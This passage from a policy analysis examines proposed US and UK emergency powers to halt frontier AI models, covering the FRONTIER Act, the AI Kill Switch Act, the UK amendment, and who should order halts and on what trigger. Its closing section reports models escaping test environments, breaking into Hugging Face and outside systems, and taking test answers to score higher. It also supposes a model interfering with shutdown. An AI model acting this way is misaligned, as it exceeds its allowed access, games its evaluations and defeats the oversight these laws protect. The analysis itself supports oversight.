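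The complaint that the order had no standard is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Officials said that models at the level of Mythos would have to go through the government, but published no measure of that level. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish them as a control for every developer. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale that would rate jailbreaks by how much ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A scale written by developers would need independent checking, but it would at least give the two sides specific criteria to discuss.

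The order may also discourage developers from telling the government about their models. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials several times before releasing Fable 5 and heard no objection. In July, Kessler reminded companies that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review process in the June executive order. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reasonably asks how voluntary that process now is.

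### Amodei's proposal

Days before the letter arrived, Amodei published an essay calling for the government to have the power to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model. As Rozenshtein quotes the essay, the power would apply if a model presented "unacceptable risks" in light of a third-party assessment, and would need protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. After the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

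Amodei's trigger is hardly more precise than the export rule's, which also refers to an "unacceptable risk". His main improvement is the outside assessment. Amazon's report might have provided part of that assessment in June, but Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells its models, so an independent evaluator would have been better. Congress would need to decide how long the government could stop a model while the evaluator worked. Otherwise, in an emergency, officials would have to wait for the assessment or use an export letter again.

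His proposal covers only deployment, so it would leave the North cluster running. It also might not replace Commerce's existing power. The FRONTIER Act, one of the bills now before Congress, addresses that problem with an exclusivity clause that would bar some actions like the June order.

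## July to December 2026: emergency orders proposed in Congress

On July 23, 2026, members of the House introduced two bills that would give officials the express power over AI models that the Commerce Department lacked in June. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of mass casualties or very large property damage of specified kinds. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), from Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a "covered incident", a listed event that has already happened outside structured testing.

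### Where the bills came from

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have required developers to join a federal testing program before deploying their most advanced systems. The 2026 bills add emergency orders.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The sponsors took seven weeks to turn that draft into a bill. Rep. Lori Trahan's office quoted one supporter as saying that they had tightened the deadlines and "added new teeth".

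Both bills appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. But the posted text of the Kill Switch Act is date-stamped July 13, more than a week before the disclosure, so the breach probably helped publicize the bill more than it shaped the wording.

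### Forty-five days on a preliminary determination

Suppose that on day 41 of the run at Tarn Valley, the partly trained model on the North cluster begins breaking into water companies' control systems without being told to. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, before completing a formal finding or a technical assessment.

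Before issuing an order, the Secretary would normally have to notify the developer and let it respond and fix the problem. If the risk were too imminent for that, the Secretary could skip this step but would have to explain why in writing and serve the explanation with the order. The Secretary would then have to promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

The order binds the developer as soon as it is served. It must identify the model, describe the dangerous conduct "with reasonable particularity", set a timeline for compliance and state the criteria for rescission. If a repair could remove the danger, the order must describe the repair. These requirements would be a large improvement on Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic.

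An order can also be narrow. The Secretary could restrict particular people, uses or channels of access, or suspend work only while a named safeguard is missing. At Tarn Valley, the order might stop the run until the developer closes the North cluster's outside links.

A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and cannot issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. A Secretary who does not issue a final order in time therefore loses the power to halt that activity on the same facts.

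A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. A halt could last for years if the Secretary made a new finding about four times a year. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions for security and trade secrets. Provisional orders go to congressional committees within three days, but the bill does not require the Secretary to publish them.

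The Secretary must lift either kind of order once the developer meets the stated criteria or the imminent risk has passed. The developer can apply to have an order lifted at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. If the Secretary refuses, later applications must present new facts.

### A hearing before the Secretary's own officer

The developer has ten days to request an expedited hearing on the provisional order. The Secretary can appoint the hearing officer and has thirty days from the request to hold the hearing and decide, so even a developer that applies immediately could wait a month.

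At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence supports the order". The nuclear rule uses the same phrase, and the NRC likewise places the burden of persuasion on its staff. The bill does not define the phrase, so a court would probably look to the nuclear cases, where it means more than suspicion but less than full proof.

The developer would get more information than a nuclear licensee does, because the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to make available everything the Secretary relied on. The hearing provision has no exception for classified material, although the reports to Congress may include a classified annex. If an intelligence report showed that a foreign government had stolen the model, the Secretary would have to show the developer that report or justify the order without relying on it.

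The bill does not specify what happens if the developer wins. It mentions setting an order aside after a hearing, but it only requires the Secretary to rule on the developer's application before issuing a final order, whichever side the ruling favors. A judge would probably strike down a final order based on evidence that the Secretary had just found inadequate. If the Secretary does not issue a final order, the halt ends within seven days of the ruling.

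### The wait for a judge

Courts ordinarily cannot review or pause a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. After that, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. The court can set the order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Either side then has thirty days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

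A court can review the order only after the Secretary issues a final one, so if a provisional order lapses without a final order, the developer can never challenge it. The developer at Tarn Valley could pay $216 million in rent for 45 idle days without a judge deciding whether the order complied with the statute. A bank, by contrast, can challenge a temporary order in court within ten days.

The bill preserves claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority, violates the Constitution. That exception may not cover a developer who claims that the Secretary is punishing it for its political views, because the developer would be challenging one order and could accept that section 8 itself is valid. A judge might hear the claim anyway, since courts usually require very clear language before concluding that Congress has closed off constitutional claims.

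The sponsors could defend the delay by arguing that a judge on the first day would have little evidence and a highly technical dispute to decide. A mistaken stay could restart the North cluster while the model was still attacking water systems. That risk is a good reason to keep the halt in force for a few days, but a much weaker one after a month.

### An exclusive power with a way around it

Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a developer's work on a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8 or another statute that expressly referred to it. Any other such order would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately.

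Whether the exclusivity clause applies depends on the reason for an action. If Commerce sent another export letter because a model might help attackers cause mass casualties within days, the developer could invoke the clause. But the June letter relied on the risk that foreign military-intelligence users would obtain the models. An official could give the same reason again and argue that the clause did not apply. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, which would be difficult if the official had written little down.

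The clause could also limit the Kill Switch Act, which does not refer to section 8. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a Homeland Security order might be unenforceable whenever the incident also presented an imminent catastrophic risk, which is when an order would matter most. Adding one sentence to the Kill Switch Act would solve this.

### The Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to issue a rule requiring companies to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off all its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. The last of these would let the hospital group at Tarn Valley keep its summaries. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not require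 a shutdown capability, so the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order that the developer had no quick way to obey.

After determining that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance through an audit, remote data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Section 8 has no comparable check, so Commerce might have to take the developer's word that a training run had stopped.

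The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary has five days to answer, and failing to answer counts as a refusal. The order stays in force throughout. Within 60 days of the order, the company can also ask the D.C. Circuit to review it.

The Kill Switch Act does not require the company to petition the Secretary first, so the company could ask a court for a stay on the day of the order, weeks earlier than the FRONTIER Act would allow. But it would have fewer protections than under the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act gives the company no hearing on the order and no right to see the evidence, and it does not assign the burden of proof or set a deadline for the court.

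The order has no expiry date or rescission criteria, and the Secretary has no duty to lift it when the danger is over. Once the model is safe, the developer could argue that the order is no longer proportionate, but it would have to persuade the official who issued the order or go to court. Anthropic spent eighteen days negotiating in June because of the same weakness.

Under a clause on minor violations, a violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The clause covers the whole section, including emergency orders. If the shutdown switch failed because of a software bug, the developer could claim 30 days to repair it while the model kept running. Congress should exclude emergency orders from this grace period.

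### One order under each bill

The timeline below assumes that the government acts without warning, the developer uses nearly all the time it has, and the officials meet their deadlines. Day 0 is the day of the order.

| Day | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | Provisional order takes effect | Order issued; the company can already go to court |
| 2 | | Last day to petition the Secretary |
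| 3 | Congress receives the order | |
| 7 | | Secretary answers, or the petition fails automatically |
| 10 | Last day to request a hearing | |
| 40 | Secretary rules after the hearing | |
| 44 | Final order; ordinary court review becomes possible | |
| 54 | Court sets a schedule if the developer sued on day 44 | |
| 60 | | Last day to petition the D.C. Circuit |
| 134 | Final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | Order still in force |

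Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that skipped the hearing might get to court sooner, because the Secretary could then issue a final order on day 11. But the Secretary would not have to act that early, and the developer would have given up its only chance to test the evidence before the case reached court.

### Training, internal use and the building

The FRONTIER Act expressly covers a model's development, deployment and internal use, so an order could stop the training run on the North cluster. The developer could still dispute whether the bill's definitions apply. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the North cluster would reach that total only around day 35. The bill counts a company as a frontier developer once it has started training such a model, but does not make clear whether the unfinished model already counts as a frontier model. An order on day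 20 would therefore be harder to defend than one on day 41.

The definition also requires that a company make the model available or use it in interstate or foreign commerce. A developer could argue that an unfinished model meets neither condition. That argument should fail, because the word "development" in section 8 would then cover very little.

The bill deals well with attempts to restart a model under another name. Unless it says otherwise, an order covers later versions made by changing the model's weights and any new model trained in substantial part on the original model's outputs. The Secretary would have to amend the order to cover a model that the developer built from scratch without using the old one.

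The actions listed in the Kill Switch Act concern running a model and giving people access to it, and do not include stopping training. An order "may include" those actions, so a government lawyer could argue that the list only gives examples. The developer would have the stronger argument, because Congress would have named inference but left out training, and the major questions cases make courts wary of filling such gaps. At Tarn Valley, the bill would be much more useful against the public service on the South cluster than against training.

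It is unclear whether the bill covers models that a company uses only internally. A company is covered only if it earned at least $500 million in the previous year from technology that it offers to others and that took more than $100 million of computing, at market prices, to develop. At two dollars per chip-hour, the North cluster's run would pass $100 million on day 21. But the bill could require the company to offer that particular model to others, or only some model of that size. Broadband Breakfast reads it the first way. On the second reading, the department could stop an unreleased model at a company that sells a different one, which would be the more sensible rule.

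Neither bill licenses a computing facility or lets an official close one. But a FRONTIER Act order would bind anyone who knows about it and works with the developer on the suspended activity. If Commerce sent a copy of the order to Tarn Valley's cloud operator, the operator would break the law by knowingly continuing to run the job. The East cluster's forty tenants could continue their work. The Kill Switch Act would bind only the covered company, and an operator that rents out chips without offering its own model would probably not be covered.

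Like a European recall, neither emergency power would help much once a developer has published a model's weights.

### Fines and prison

A person who violates an order under the FRONTIER Act would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. A willful violation could also bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. The Attorney General would have to sue for the civil penalty in federal court, which would avoid most of the dispute over jury trials that followed *Jarkesy*. If the developer has violated the order or is about to, the court would have to order it to comply.

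The Kill Switch Act sets a higher maximum fine for defying an emergency order, $20 million a day, and a maximum of $2 million a day for other violations. It has no criminal penalty. Homeland Security would impose the fines itself after a hearing, so a developer could cite *Jarkesy* and demand a jury.

Neither emergency provision includes compensation for a mistaken halt or protects a company from its customers' claims if it obeys an order. The developer and its customers would have to rely on their contracts and the Fifth Amendment.

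### Objections from both directions

On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent. It would require a kill switch but let the company decide whether to use it. Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul wanted Congress to study the technology first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. Kennedy answered that another study would only cause delay.

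Paul's question partly applies to Lieu's bill too. The bill's $500 million revenue test would exclude an ordinary clinic or a small software company. But the bill also covers businesses that operate systems incorporating a frontier model, so it could cover a very large medical-software company. It does not specify how to count revenue when the model is only one part of a product.

Anthropic objects to who would make the decision. Under a draft bill it shared privately with members of Congress, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The developer would get an independent decision before its model was halted, but the model would keep running until the judge acted, and the published description gives no deadline for that. A better compromise might let Commerce stop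 the model for two or three days while a judge considered the request.

The longest dispute over the FRONTIER Act has been about state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, defended it as a uniform alternative to fifty sets of rules, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the advocacy group Public Knowledge came to support the bill after the sponsors narrowed its effect on state law. Lieu has said he would reject federal standards that prevent states from going further.

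### The bills in December 2026

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. The full text had not appeared when Broadband Breakfast published *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) on November 29. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements covering AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. It is unverified whether Trahan has changed the emergency orders in section 8. Obernolte had not agreed to the revisions by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

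Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before its session ends on January 3. He told Bloomberg Government in November that this "can be done in a lame duck session", but the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee late that month, which left very little time for a vote in both chambers. After that comment, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, so he will have more influence over the agenda in the new Congress.

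The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) and does not appear to have moved since. Any bill that does not become law by January 3 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Both totals are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate. A halt power will therefore need some Republican support and probably President Trump's signature. He may find the exclusivity clause hard to accept, because it would limit his administration's freedom to act as it did in June.

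## June to December 2026: who should give the order, and to whom

Both House bills would give the halt power to a cabinet secretary, whom the President can dismiss at will. Congress could instead choose the President, an independent commission, agency staff or a judge, and a state could create its own halt power. British legislators spent the summer arguing over a proposal to give the power to ministers. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier objected in October that lawmakers' plans for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when. That criticism is too harsh on the FRONTIER Act, which names an official and lists the harms, but it fits the British proposal fairly well.

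### Alex Sobel's amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, told the House of Commons on June 2 that Britain had no "big red button" for shutting down a dangerous data center, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). He wanted a last-resort power against AI-driven cyberattacks and against superintelligent AI that uses British data centers. *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, by the campaign group ControlAI, describes how the group worked with him on the amendment, which more than ten MPs from several parties supported.

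Sobel proposed adding the power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates security rules for essential services. His clause, in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have allowed regulations that let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system used or deployed by one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that:

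- somebody or something had compromised the security or operation of a relevant network
- the use or operation of an AI system had caused or contributed to this
- the compromise was reasonably likely to cause or contribute to large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life

The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. Data center operators would have had to install shutdown equipment, maintain a secure line for receiving orders and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting.

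The clause was narrower than Sobel described. He told MPs that the government could act on sufficient evidence that things would go wrong, but the text required an existing compromise. It also covered an AI system only if a substantial number of people in Britain, or providers of essential services, had access to the system. The clause probably would not have covered an unreleased model that broke out of a test, as in the Hugging Face breach.

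The provision for court review also had a gap. It would have let a company ask the High Court for relief, including compensation, if officials closed its premises because they suspected an offense under the regulations, but not if they issued an ordinary shutdown order. To challenge an ordinary order, the company would have had to use Britain's general law of judicial review.

The term "Secretary of State" is also imprecise, because in British law any minister with that title can normally use a power given to "the Secretary of State". The department that introduced the bill no longer exists, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, and a different one has taken over. Officials can often sign in a minister's name, but not always. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from prison in the 1970s, because the Secretary of State had not personally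 considered the order detaining him. A halt law should state who can sign an order, including outside office hours.

### What happened in Parliament

The Commons debated the clause on June 16, four days after Lutnick's letter took Fable 5 offline. Sobel argued that Britain can regulate data centers on its own soil, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited the Fable 5 order as an example of how a foreign government's decision could disrupt British services.

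MPs voted on three amendments that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They rejected one on digital sovereignty by 255 votes to 77. Another concerned a register of hostile foreign powers. It is unverified whether the third was Sobel's or how the minister answered him. The bill passed its final Commons stage the same day (Hansard (2026)) and went to the House of Lords without his clause.

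Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a revised version with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. It appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which runs to August 26. The new version put duties on companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale as well as on data center operators, with a maximum prison sentence of two years for breaches. It did not fix the gap in court review. The drafters also renumbered the clause without updating its cross-references, so the High Court provision pointed to the wrong subsections.

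Clement-Jones separately proposed powers for the AI Security Institute, the government body whose staff test AI models. The institute would have been able to set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect those systems, and require a company to suspend any that failed. Another amendment would have required the institute's approval before some AI products became available in Britain.

The government rejected the kill switch on September 11. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and reports their argument that blocking models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is a good objection to relying on a national switch alone, but it is weak in the case Sobel described, where the computers doing the damage are in a British building.

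TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* treats the Lords proposal as dead, though it is unverified whether peers voted on it. Sobel also planned a separate AI Security Bill, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, but it is unverified whether he introduced it.

On October 19 the government proposed its own amendment to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a more modest power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI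 agent. When Onwurah asked the minister for an example, he said he might have to write to her.

Neither account describes a power to stop anything. It is unverified whether the bill has become law.

### A president or a cabinet secretary

A president can act within minutes of a briefing and order several departments to cooperate, and voters know whom to blame. But the President would depend on advisers for the technical facts, and is the official whom company executives, donors and foreign leaders most want to influence. Giving the President this power would also weaken court review, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act.

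A cabinet secretary can act almost as quickly, has expert staff and is subject to that Act unless Congress provides otherwise. The Commerce Department has the federal center that tests AI models, but it also promotes American business. Homeland Security has more experience with attacks on infrastructure but less with evaluating models. Either secretary is likely to face pressure from the White House, and the president can dismiss a secretary who resists it.

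Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused, so a secretary might order a halt on weak grounds to look decisive. The same secretary might refuse to order a justified halt because the developer is about to sell shares.

### An independent commission after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress has traditionally protected regulators from this pressure by creating commissions whose members serve fixed terms and come from both parties. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the President remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

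President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of that commission, in March 2025 without citing any of those grounds. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, his lawyers asked the Court to overrule the 1935 decision. The Court let him keep her out of office while it considered the case, and it heard arguments in December 2025. The outcome is unverified.

If Trump won, Congress could still create an AI commission with fixed terms and seats for both parties, but the President could probably fire any member who voted to halt a favored company's training run. If Slaughter won, Congress could make such a firing much harder. A drafter shouldn't depend on the Court's answer, because a President might act before it comes. Trump removed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025, before the Court had heard the case.

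A safer design would make interference visible. Technical staff could be required to sign a written assessment before the commission votes, and Congress could receive it within a day. The President might still fire the commissioners, but Congress would know what the staff had concluded.

Commissions are also slow. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a reorganization plan gave the NRC's chairman alone the Commission's powers in an emergency at a particular licensed facility and required the chairman to report to the other members afterwards. The chairman could then act without convening all five members, but the change also concentrated power. In 2011 fellow commissioners complained that Chairman Gregory Jaczko had used emergency powers in response to the Fukushima accident in Japan, which did not involve an NRC-licensed facility.

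### Inspectors, judges and states

Agency staff are the fastest and best-informed candidates to give the order. Mine inspectors already close dangerous areas on the spot, and an inspector at Tarn Valley could read the North cluster's logs before officials in Washington knew of a problem. Civil service rules give career staff some protection from dismissal. But voters cannot remove them, and many people would be uneasy about one inspector idling a site worth almost $10 billion.

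The Constitution also limits how much authority Congress can give agency staff. Officials with significant authority must be appointed as it prescribes. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court objected to patent office judges making final decisions that no superior could review. A secretary or the head of the agency should therefore be able to review an inspector's order to halt.

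Federal judges have the strongest protection from political pressure because they are appointed for life. They can also act quickly, as they do when they approve search warrants by telephone. But they usually have limited technical knowledge, and a judge who hears only the agency's side at short notice will find it hard to tell a dangerous test result from a faulty test.

State officials may know a local site better than federal ones do. California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office since January 2026, so the state may hear of a danger early, but the law doesn't let that office halt a training run. California issued an executive order in October 2026, and the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* appeared on November 16. It is unverified whether either would let a state official order a halt, and if so, on what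 evidence and with what court review.

A state order would have limited reach. If Tarn Valley were in Nevada, a California official could try to order a developer in San Francisco to stop, but could not send an inspector to the site to check. The developer would also argue that California was regulating work in Nevada. With fifty states able to act, some official would probably be willing to stop a dangerous run, but a developer might also face fifty sets of demands.

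### A short order and a second decision

Congress could split the power between candidates, and section 12 of Britain's Food Safety Act 1990 offers a good model. An enforcement officer who finds an imminent risk to health can close a food business at once. The closure lapses after three days unless the officer applies to a court. The local authority must compensate the owner unless the officer applied in time and the court finds that the risk existed when the officer acted.

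The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives the second decision to Parliament. In a serious emergency, the government can make temporary regulations that prohibit specified activities or requisition property. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and in any case after thirty days. Ministers could arguably use the Act to stop a data center, which weakens Sobel's claim that Britain has no such power. But the Act has strict conditions, no government appears to have used this part of it, and it does not require operators to install a switch.

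American surveillance law shows how a judge could handle secret evidence. The Attorney General can authorize some foreign-intelligence surveillance in an emergency, but must notify a special court and apply for its approval within seven days. Critics say the court approves almost everything, partly because it usually hears only the government. A court for AI halts could partly avoid this problem by also hearing the developer or a security-cleared lawyer acting for it.

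As a hypothetical example of what a second decision adds, suppose an official would halt 90 of every 100 dangerous training runs and 20 of every 100 harmless ones, and a judge would make mistakes at the same rates, independently of the official.

| | Dangerous runs stopped (of 100) | Harmless runs stopped (of 100) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Official alone | 90 | 20 |
| Both must agree before any halt | 81 | 4 |
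| Official first, judge within three days | 90, then 81 | 20, then 4 |

Under the third design, sixteen harmless runs lose three days instead of a month or more, but nine dangerous runs restart. The benefit also depends on the judge's independence, because a judge who reads only the official's file will tend to repeat the official's mistakes.

At Tarn Valley, a senior technical official could halt the North cluster for 72 hours, at a cost of $14.4 million in rent. The order would then lapse unless a judge heard both sides and found adequate evidence to extend it for up to thirty days. If an attack was still under way and the court could not sit in time, the official could extend the halt once, for 24 hours. The Secretary could lift the halt at any time, but would have to publish the reasons. The Secretary's power would satisfy the need for a superior who can review the official, and the duty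 to publish reasons would make it harder for the White House to rescue a friend quietly.

This design is better than giving a secretary the whole power because the most knowledgeable person acts first and the most independent person decides whether to continue. It would still fail if the agency could not hire enough people who understand the models.

### Four possible recipients

The official also has to choose whom to order. The table assumes that the danger comes from the training run on the North cluster.

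| Recipient | What it could stop | Bystanders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The run, at Tarn Valley or elsewhere | None | The agency may have to take its word |
| Cloud operator | The North cluster | None, if it can isolate the cluster | It cannot stop a copy at another company's site |
| Building owner | Probably the whole site | The hospital group and forty tenants | Its lease may give it no access to the machines |
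| Electric utility | The whole site | The same customers, and a grid that suddenly loses 200 megawatts of demand | Backup generators could keep the chips running |

The developer should normally receive the order, since it knows which job to stop and can save a checkpoint first. But the developer also has the most to lose from stopping, and it may not be in control. If the model has obtained the developer's passwords, it might interfere with the command to shut down.

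The cloud operator can isolate the cluster without the developer's help. It also has less reason than the developer to resist, unless it has invested in the developer, as Amazon has in Anthropic. An official should therefore serve the order on both companies at the same time. The developer could have fifteen minutes to save its work and stop, after which the operator would disconnect the cluster.

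The revised British clause would have made this harder. Unlike Sobel's, it treated an unreleased model running in a data center as a possible cause of an emergency. But it let the minister shut down an AI system only if a company had deployed it on a substantial scale. For an unreleased model like the one on the North cluster, the minister could have issued an order only against the data center. A minister could argue that a power to close the whole site includes a power to close part of it, but the drafters should have written that into the clause.

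An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues in TechRadar that a broad shutdown can do more harm than the incident it is meant to contain. He would rather revoke an AI agent's access to particular systems and leave everything else running. Revoking access is the best first step if engineers know which passwords and network paths the agent is using. But he also says the companies in recent incidents had not fully mapped their own systems, so an official might still need to disconnect a whole cluster while engineers trace the agent's access.

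The building owner and the utility should receive orders only if the developer and the operator refuse or cannot act. The owner could let inspectors in and perhaps shut off power to one hall. Before the utility cut the supply, the official would need to tell the grid operator about the lost demand, give the hospital group time to switch to another service, and find out how much diesel was on site.

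## July to December 2026: what should trigger a halt

An official with the power to stop the North cluster at Tarn Valley still needs a trigger, the fact or finding that permits or requires a halt. A trigger that is too strict will delay the order until after the damage, while one that is too loose will let the official stop almost anything. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a November article for corporate risk officers, criticizes proposals in California and Congress for assuming that somebody can recognize an imminent catastrophe. This is a little unfair to the two House bills, which define their triggers at some length, but those definitions fit the events of summer 2026 badly.

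### Five kinds of trigger

A law could allow a halt on any of these grounds:

- **Harm done:** damage above a set level has already happened.
- **A listed incident:** a named event has happened, such as a model interfering with an instruction to shut down, whether or not it caused damage.
- **A capability threshold:** tests show that a model can do something dangerous, even if it has never done it outside a test.
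- **Loss of oversight:** the people responsible can no longer see or control what a model is doing, or have skipped a check that would tell them.
- **An open standard of prudence:** a company has been careless by the standards of its field, as with the banking phrase "unsafe or unsound practice".

Harm is the easiest ground to prove, but waiting for it defeats much of the purpose of an emergency power. A capability threshold can trigger a halt months before any harm, but it applies equally to well-guarded and badly guarded models. Loss of oversight can also come before harm, and an inspector can prove it without predicting what the model will do, though some harmless lapses will stop work. A standard of prudence can cover practices that nobody thought to list, but AI developers have few settled practices to judge conduct against.

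### The wording of the two bills

The US House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The catastrophic risk must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

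The model must also contribute in one of three ways. It could provide help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It could carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

This trigger depends on a forecast of harm, and much of the evidence for it would come from tests of the model's capabilities. The bill does not define "material" as a probability or "impending" as a number of days. It excludes the risk from information that people can already find in a similar form, unless the other source is also a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's argument in June that rival models gave the same help as Fable 5 would therefore not qualify for the exclusion, but its argument that the software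 flaws were already known might.

The AI Kill Switch Act instead depends on a covered incident that "has occurred". In the US House of Representatives text, one kind is harm done: unintended conduct by a model that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The others are listed incidents that need not harm anyone:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down
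- a model's concealment of "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Each of these counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it or provoking it to misbehave.

### Four events to test them on

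On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in an internal test of hacking skill had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The models took test answers from Hugging Face's live database, apparently to do better on the test. They also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's staff had detected the intrusion and begun containing it before the two companies' teams made contact.

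Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models entered the real systems of outside organizations. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a connection open. In the most serious incident, a model reached several hundred rows of an organization's live data. In another, a model's actions affected 15 outside systems, one of them at a security company. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The newest model stopped when it recognized that its target was real, but the oldest continued.

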